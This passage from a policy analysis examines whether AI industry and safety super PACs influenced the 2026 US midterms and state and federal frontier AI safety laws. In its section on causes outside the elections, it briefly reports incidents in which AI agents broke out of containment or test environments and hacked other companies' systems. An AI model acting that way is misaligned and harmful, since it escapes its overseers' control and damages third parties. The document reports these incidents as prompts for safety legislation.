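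For the general election alone, PaidForPolitics' *AI & data centers* calculates that 69% of the $6.8 million Think Big and American Mission spent in called races supported winners. That figure excludes Building the Future, which spent $2.51 million, all of it for Graham. Including that committee lowers the share on the winning side to 50%, or about $4.7 million of $9.3 million. Public First's network had 77% of its spending on the winning side, but it spent only $1.1 million.

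The average for all outside groups was 44%, so neither network did badly by comparison. But rates differed widely by party. The Senate Leadership Fund, which supports Republicans, spent 3% of its $345.1 million on winners, and Elon Musk's America PAC spent 1% of its $86.7 million on them. WinSenate, which supports Democrats, spent all of its $281.5 million on winners. With such a large gap between the parties, a group's general election rate mostly reflects which party it supported. Leading the Future did better than the Republican groups mainly because it also supported Democrats and chose safe seats.

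### Does campaign spending change votes?

None of these rates shows whether the money caused a win, because donors prefer candidates who look likely to win. PaidForPolitics found that the side with more outside money won 230 of 332 two-candidate races, a pattern that would appear even if ads had no effect.

Experiments avoid this problem by choosing at random which voters a campaign contacts, typically through canvassers or mail, then surveying both contacted and uncontacted voters about whom they support. Kalla and Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine of their own. Their best estimate of the average effect on whom people vote for in a general election was zero. Messages sent long before election day sometimes worked at first, but the effect faded. The main exception came when a candidate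 held unusually unpopular positions and the campaign worked hard to find voters it could persuade.

They did find meaningful persuasion in primaries and ballot measure campaigns. In a general election, most voters can choose by party label, so a leaflet has little effect. In a primary, all the candidates have the same label, and many voters know almost nothing else about them.

Most of those experiments tested personal contact and mail rather than television, where super PACs spend heavily. *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw, 2022) compared places that saw different amounts of advertising between 2000 and 2018. Ads won votes, mainly by persuading people rather than raising turnout, and their effects were much larger in races for lower offices than in presidential races. The effect in a Senate race with close national attention is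 probably somewhere in between.

In *The Small Effects of Political Advertising Are Small Regardless of Context*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) are more sceptical that context matters. They tested 49 ads from the 2016 presidential campaign on about 34,000 people. An ad moved vote choice by 0.7 percentage points on average, and the effect was no larger in the primary season than in the autumn. However, most people already have a view of presidential candidates, so the study may understate what an ad can do for an unknown House candidate.

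This research makes Leading the Future's preference for primaries look sensible. If $4.8 million of ads rarely changes a general election, Graham's defeat in South Carolina doesn't support the popular conclusion that the network ran a bad campaign. For the same reason, the opposing ads about her donors probably had less effect than many people believe, although Kalla and Broockman did find some effect when a candidate takes an unpopular position.

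### Opinion on AI and the data centre measures

A CNN poll in September found that over 75% of people had fears or concerns about the growth of AI, according to Rouhandeh. *Big Tech’s Millions Backfired in the Midterms*, an In These Times article by two campaigners who had organised against technology money, cites a Wall Street Journal poll in which 56% of voters called data centres a key issue in choosing whom to support for Congress.

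That 56% is hard to reconcile with the Blue Rose survey, in which AI ranked 29th of 39 issues. The difference is probably due partly to the questions, since people readily agree that an issue matters when a pollster names it, but have to weigh it against prices and health care when they rank issues. Data centres are also more immediate than AI in general, because they can affect a household's electricity bill. Make the Road Action, where the two campaigners work, surveyed voters in northeastern Pennsylvania, and more than 77% said they were worried about the growth of data centres, especially its effect on their bills.

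The best available figure on how voters react to a candidate's AI backing is still from the Data for Progress poll, in which about three-quarters of Midwestern voters said it would make them less likely to support the candidate. A better test would describe the same fictional candidate to three random groups, telling one about support from an AI super PAC, another about support from another industry's super PAC, and the third about neither. The second group is needed because voters may dislike all such money about equally.

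The ballot measures are the strongest evidence of a backlash. Stan reports that voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 measures on the day of the general election. Each vote was on one subject, without candidates or party labels, and many Republicans must have voted against data centres for the result to be so lopsided. But people usually put such measures on the ballot where opposition is already strong, so these places are not typical of the country. The votes were also about buildings that use power, water and land, and a voter who opposes a nearby data centre may have no opinion on whether AI developers should publish safety plans.

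### Backlash or national swing?

Chow (2026) wrote in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that voter opposition to data centres helped shape key races. In These Times attributed the defeats of two Pennsylvania Republicans partly to their support for AI and data centres. Both claims are hard to test because views on data centres now follow party lines. Rouhandeh reports that Newsweek scored members of Congress from 1 (sceptic) to 5 (booster), and that Republicans averaged 3.64 on data centres and Democrats 1.97. Republicans lost across the country that year, so supporters of data centres would have lost races even if the issue had not changed any votes.

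The swing toward Democrats was very large. Yglesias (2026) wrote in *Slow Boring candidates won the midterms* that the national climate was just over four points better for Democrats than the polls had suggested. Peters-Mavetz wrote the next day that Democrats had won or were leading in 33 seats that Trump had carried by at least ten points. Gioino (2026) reported in *‘This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics’* that candidates backed by many kinds of rich supporters lost. The billionaire Vivek Ramaswamy, for example, lost his race for governor of Ohio.

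Four of the Republicans backed by Public First's network, which wants stronger AI safeguards, lost. If voters had mainly been punishing friends of the AI industry, Public First's Republicans should have done noticeably better than those backed by Leading the Future. At least some of the network's ads for them did not mention AI, and voters may not have known or cared which network backed which candidate. In that case, they can hardly have been choosing between two approaches to AI policy.

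Races between two members of the same party are also useful evidence because a national swing doesn't favour either candidate. In California's 34th District, Jimmy Gomez, a Democrat whom In These Times describes as "pro-tech", lost to a progressive in what Punchbowl News called an "AI proxy battle". The result is consistent with a backlash, but one race in Los Angeles is weak evidence, and progressives also beat incumbents for reasons unrelated to technology.

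The national swing therefore explains most of the networks' losses in November. The ballot measures show that hostility to data centres crossed party lines, and it may have contributed a little to the swing. A researcher could estimate how much by comparing the change in the Democratic vote since 2024 in counties with a proposed data centre and in similar counties without one. If both groups moved about equally, the issue decided few races, but if the counties with a proposed data centre moved several points further towards the Democrats, Republicans probably lost some of the closest seats over it. To find out whether the networks' spending made things worse for the party, the researcher would also have to compare Republican candidates who received AI money with similar ones who did not.

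## What happened to AI safety laws while the money was spent

Congress rejected the AI industry's main request, a ban on state AI laws, before either network of super PACs existed, so the networks' spending cannot have influenced that decision. The governors of California and New York signed frontier safety laws before the networks had bought many ads.

| Date | Law | Election money |
|---|---|---|
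| July 2025 | Senate votes 99–1 to remove a ban on state AI laws | Neither network exists |
| August–September 2025 | California's governor signs SB 53 | Leading the Future launches and receives $50 million |
| November–December 2025 | Preemption fails again in Congress; Trump signs an order against state AI laws; New York's governor signs a weakened RAISE Act | Public First launches; Leading the Future names Alex Bores as its first target |
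| February–May 2026 | Utah's frontier safety bill dies; Illinois legislators pass SB 315 | Both networks spend on primaries |
| June–July 2026 | Two House members introduce the FRONTIER Act; Illinois's governor signs SB 315 | Bores loses his primary |
| November–December 2026 | Members of Congress publish the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and a new FRONTIER Act | Democrats win Congress |

### The course of preemption

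In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of President Trump's budget bill. In the Senate, Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, made it a condition of federal broadband funding. Seventeen Republican governors asked Congress to drop it, and Marsha Blackburn, who had briefly agreed to a five-year version, turned against it. On 1 July senators voted 99–1 to remove it. The margin was wider than the actual opposition, since Cruz himself voted for removal once he had lost. But the other Republicans' objections were real. The vote came eight weeks before Leading the Future launched.

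Supporters of preemption tried again that autumn through the defence bill, which attracts unrelated proposals because Congress passes it every year. By then Leading the Future had its $50 million, and its network ran a $10 million campaign for preemption. House leaders gave up in early December because members of both parties still objected. The AI provisions in the bill Congress passed that month dealt with how the military and intelligence agencies assess and use the technology, according to Tech Policy Press. NOTUS's *The AI Super PAC Fight That Might Shape the Midterms* concluded that the industry had won nothing significant in Congress that year.

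Trump then acted without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, which told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to fight state AI laws in court. States whose AI laws the administration considers "onerous" would also lose access to part of a federal broadband fund. An executive order cannot cancel a state law, because only Congress, or an agency it has empowered, can preempt one. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center has raised this objection at every step, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The task force must therefore persuade a judge that a state law conflicts with an existing federal statute or with the Constitution. In late November 2026 Broadband Breakfast was still asking whether the task force would get a court ruling before Congress wrote a statute.

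However, lawsuits can influence legislation without a ruling. xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's 2024 AI act, which covered AI used in decisions such as hiring and lending rather than frontier models. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement. The suits may have led the legislature to act sooner, but Polis had already asked for changes when he signed the original act, more than a year before the AI super PACs appeared.

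Congress returned to preemption in June, when Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have blocked some state laws for three years, Roll Call reported in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The preemption clause covered laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety, but thought the clause made it do more harm than good.

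The two members introduced the safety part of the draft as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. This version barred states from imposing new duties on developers in only three areas, risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports, but these make up most of a frontier safety law. On 19 November Trahan published a rewrite with "floor preemption", which would override only state laws weaker than the federal one.

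Suppose Congress required developers to report incidents within ten days. If the federal rule were a ceiling, New York could no longer require a report within 72 hours. If it were a floor, New York could keep its deadline, but California's would drop from 15 days to ten. Deadlines would still differ by state, so a floor gives the industry little of the uniformity it wants. A floor could also be hard to apply. If a state required yearly audits but allowed slower reports than the federal law, a judge or an agency would have to decide whether the state law was more protective.

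As of December 2026, no federal statute overrides the state frontier safety laws, and the leading bills in Congress would leave the stronger ones in place. The push for preemption has weakened since the networks began spending.

### California, New York and Illinois

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. It requires large frontier AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, and protects whistleblowers. Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill by the same sponsor, Scott Wiener, in 2024 and asked independent experts for advice. SB 53 drew on their report. Leading the Future had launched only a month before the signing, too late to have had much effect on the bill.

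New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul pressed legislators to accept changes before she signed it that December, as CNBC reported. The main ones were:

| | Bill that legislators passed | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Which developers | Over $100 million spent on computing for training | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Dangerous models | No release if it creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No such ban |
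| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million |

The loss of the original bill's ban on releasing dangerous models matters most. Under a transparency law, a developer can publish a weak safety plan, follow it and legally release such a model.

Of all the changes to state law in this period, this one is the easiest to connect with election money. Leading the Future named Bores, the bill's sponsor, as its target on 17 November, while the bill was waiting for Hochul's signature. She was about to run for re-election and had good reason to avoid a wealthy opponent. CNBC reported that the network opposed Bores largely because he had pushed for the stronger version. But the changes may have had other causes. Most of them brought the bill closer to California's SB 53, which gave Hochul a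 ready-made compromise, and technology companies could lobby her directly. Drafts from her office would help to show whether the threat to Bores mattered, because if her staff had already proposed the California model in the summer, the threat did not produce it.

Illinois went further than either state. Its legislature passed SB 315 by late May 2026, and the governor signed it in July. It is the first state law requiring yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor can check whether a company follows its published plan, which outsiders otherwise have to take on trust. Illinois legislators voted for the bill while Think Big, Leading the Future's committee for Democratic races, was running ads against Bores.

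A similar bill failed in Utah, and election spending does not seem to have been the reason. HB 286, sponsored by Republican Doug Fiefia, would have required large developers to publish safety plans, and to publish child protection plans for popular chatbots. It passed a House committee without dissent. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

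### Three bills in Congress

None of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee in the summer of 2026 had reached the House floor by mid-September, as Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Later that month, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) thought that Congress might at most pass a weak measure on electricity costs before the midterms. It was after the election that members published the strictest proposals so far. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compared the three main ones:

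| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Lori Trahan (D) | Adam Schiff (D) | Sara Jacobs (D), Don Beyer (D), Celeste Maloy (R) |
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Rule for release | Government may block dangerous models | Developer needs approval first | Model must meet government standards |
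| Stronger state laws | Survive | Survive | Survive |

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, is the strictest. It would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. It would also let a federal testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, limit how fast a developer's models may gain capabilities and require human oversight of the work. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research. But most of the measures, apart from emergency orders to halt a model, would take 18 months to start, a long time at the current pace of AI development.

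None of these bills is close to becoming law. Any that have not passed when this Congress ends in early January will lapse. Democrats will then control both chambers, but Trump can veto what they pass. Obernolte, who co-wrote the original FRONTIER Act, has not formally joined the new version, although Trahan says they are still talking. Perhaps he would accept the safety rules only with stronger preemption. If so, the sponsors will have to either weaken the bill to win his support or proceed with only Democratic support.

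### OpenAI and Leading the Future change their positions

OpenAI has changed its position more than once. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the company once called for licences for powerful models, much as the MONITOR Act does now. In 2025 it supported the moratorium on state laws. In the spring of 2026 it supported an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability, then withdrew its support within weeks and endorsed SB 315, as Transformer reported.

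Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, calls the new approach "reverse federalism", in which states pass similar laws and Congress then turns them into a national one. In its public policy agenda of 3 June, OpenAI (2026) supported SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, and said it would support preemption of state laws on the same risks once a "comprehensive federal framework" was in place. OpenAI still wants one national rule but now accepts that it should impose some requirements. Anthropic's condition for preemption is that the federal safeguards be stronger than the state ones. The two companies could easily end up on opposite sides of a federal bill that was comprehensive but weaker than Illinois's law.

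OpenAI probably changed its position partly because its employees had objected to the liability bill. The company also had less to gain from fighting laws that states were passing anyway. No public evidence suggests that a super PAC's spending caused the change.

Soon afterwards, Leading the Future's nonprofit, Build American AI, endorsed SB 315, which had already passed, though it objected to the audits. The network then endorsed the RAISE Act while Think Big was spending millions to defeat Bores. The explanation that the network had objected only to Bores's stronger version is hard to reconcile with its ads. An early ad attacked laws like the RAISE Act for creating a patchwork of state rules, and the final act adds to that patchwork as much as the original would have.

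The network also gave up very little by making the endorsements, since both bills had already passed, and it kept supporting candidates who opposed strict regulation. The American Innovators Network, another group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, opposed both the RAISE Act and SB 315. The network may have changed its position simply to keep OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz in the same coalition.

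### Causes outside the elections

The capabilities of AI systems did much to change the debate. Bullock dates a "remarkable shift" to April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had unprecedented hacking abilities. He found the shift clearest among Trump administration officials, who had spent months dismissing such risks. The White House has since told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, according to Hashim and colleagues. The same administration had called Utah's bill "unfixable" in February, and its position changed without a super PAC defeating anyone in the White House.

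More incidents followed that summer, including the one in which OpenAI's agents broke out of containment and hacked another company. By mid-September, Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing Senate leaders for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). In the press release *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs justified the SAFE AI Act by pointing to models that "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems", and Beyer also cited recent incidents. Politicians have good reason to mention hacking rather than donors, so their statements don't prove that the incidents prompted the bills. But the bills came shortly after the incidents and deal directly with them.

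The public also favoured safety rules before the networks had bought many ads. NOTUS cites a 2025 Gallup poll in which 80% of Americans supported AI safety even if it meant slower development.

Lobbying is harder to separate from election money because the same people do both. Brad Carson was president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) when he helped found Public First. On 16 September 2026, ARI and other groups sent Senate leaders a letter asking for binding safety standards, mandatory independent audits and a federal floor (ARI 2026). Each of these ideas appears in at least one of the later bills. If the letter helped, Carson's side gained influence through ordinary advocacy, which it could have done without a super PAC.

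### Choosing who is elected

Nearly all the candidates who won new seats in 2026 take office in January 2027, so they cannot be the reason for any of the laws and bills above. Clay Fuller of Georgia, who won a special election, is an exception. The money may still affect future votes. The Texas Tribune quoted Paul Jorgensen, who researches campaign finance at the University of Texas Rio Grande Valley, as saying it would "certainly have an effect on how members of Congress vote".

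This effect will probably be small even in the next Congress. Leading the Future may have decided the nominations of at most five new House members: Chris Gober, Jessica Steinmann, Jim Kingston, Melissa Bean and Ben McAdams. A vote on preemption would have to be very close for five members to matter. It would have to be closer still because the three Republicans' defeated rivals would probably have voted much the same way.

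Wiener and Manny Rutinel each arrive in Congress having sponsored a state AI law. They may matter more than other new members because they can draft bills as well as vote for them. But Wiener was well known in San Francisco before Anthropic's staff donated to him, and he might well have won without their donations.

Party control matters far more. A Republican House passed the moratorium in 2025, and a Democratic majority will soon decide which bills reach the floor. The AI networks did little to create that majority, since they mostly avoided contested races in November.

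### Deterring other legislators

The threat of attack ads was probably most frightening in the autumn of 2025, when nobody knew how little of the promised money would reach state races. *Lawmakers face mounting tech opposition over AI rules* (Jenkins, 2025) described an industry with three new super PACs, ready to spend possibly more than $100 million to stop state regulation. Hochul weakened the RAISE Act a few months later.

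After that, most of the evidence points the other way. Illinois passed a stronger law than New York's. On 16 June 2026, a week before Bores's primary, 203 state legislators from 42 states signed a public letter opposing the three-year freeze in the Great American AI Act. They warned that the industry would "almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court". Signing a letter takes less courage than sponsoring a bill, and 203 is under 3% of the country's state legislators. Still, a frightened politician could easily have avoided attention by not signing.

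Fiefia was one of the signers. A week later he won a Republican primary for the Utah Senate, beating the incumbent by 69.5% to 30.5%. His win shows that a Republican could defy the White House on AI safety and still win a primary. No AI super PAC is known to have run attack ads against him, so the result doesn't show whether he could have won if one had spent millions of dollars on them.

Legislators' statements about deterrence are of limited use as evidence. Bores warned that the attacks on him would frighten others, but as a candidate he gained from saying so. He told NOTUS that for AI investors $100 million was like a venture capital bet, because the returns "could be trillions". That explains why donors might try to scare legislators, but it doesn't show whether they succeeded. The best evidence would come from any legislator who dropped a bill out of fear, but such a legislator is the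 least likely to say so.

Public First tried to remove candidates' fear of raising AI policy. Carson told NOTUS that they should not have to worry that "the Death Star" would turn up at their doorstep if they did. The best evidence that this worked is the case of Celeste Maloy of Utah, the only Republican behind the SAFE AI Act. Public First's network spent $1 million supporting her in 2026, and she helped to publish the outline of the bill five months after her primary. The money may have made it safer for her to take on the industry, but it is just as possible that the network supported her because she already wanted to. If her private correspondence about the bill began before the network's first ad, that would favour the second explanation.

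The network's main candidates included only four sitting members of Congress, too few to show statistically whether its support persuaded Maloy to sponsor the bill. If it did, that would be the most useful $1 million either side spent, because a bill with no Republican sponsor has very little chance under a Republican president.

### Buying access

In *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), Joshua Kalla and David Broockman tested whether donors get better access. A political organisation asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members, all of whom had given to campaigns. The researchers randomly chose which offices would learn that the visitors were donors and which would learn only that they were constituents. Members of Congress and senior staff made themselves available three to four times as often when the office knew about the donations.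 Because the choice was random, the difference cannot come from donors being better informed or better connected.

The experiment measured meetings, not votes or changes to a bill. Its visitors were ordinary people, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic can probably see most members of Congress without donating, because lawmakers need to know what the companies' models can do. Donations should therefore buy a frontier AI developer less extra access than they buy a stranger. They may matter more for an investor or a smaller company whose expertise is easier to find elsewhere.

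Access to lawmakers is most useful while a bill is being drafted, when a small change to a definition can exempt a company without a vote. The SAFE AI Act is at that stage, and Beyer said its sponsors were still seeking input from experts and safety leaders. Companies will have strong views on the 18-month delay and on who pays when a model causes harm. If those provisions are weakened in 2027 after private meetings with donors, there will be much stronger evidence of this kind of influence than there is now.

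Outsiders would struggle to show that election spending led to private influence over bills in Congress. Freedom of information law does not cover Congress, and lobbying reports list the bills a company discussed and the chamber it contacted, but not the members it met. Campaign Legal Center argues that lobbying continues the work that election spending begins. That is plausible, but so far the three federal bills have become stricter even though the industry had plenty of access. The clearest private intervention against a frontier safety bill was the White House letter to Utah. AI donors had given heavily to the president's side, which may have made the White House more willing to listen to them, but no published evidence connects any of them to the letter.

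### Making AI a public issue

David Primo, a political scientist, defended the spending in an interview with ABC News. He said donors were using the money to persuade voters rather than bribe anyone, and that this might be "democracy functioning really well". The argument would be stronger if more of the ads had mentioned AI.

The spending probably drew attention to AI by accident. Journalists covered the fight over Bores for months, and candidates elsewhere began to attack AI donors. But in July 2026, after the Bores primary, Axios judged that candidates were not clearly winning or losing on AI alone. The sharpest change in Congress came in September, after the summer's incidents.

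Members of both parties now expect AI to affect their own elections. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, argued in an essay for Transformer that to win in 2028, his party should answer voters' worries with safeguards that still let America move fast. Trahan wrote in the same series that Democrats could not wait until then. A politician who thinks this way expects to win votes by supporting a safety law, so a hostile super PAC can deter that politician only if its opposition would outweigh the gain.
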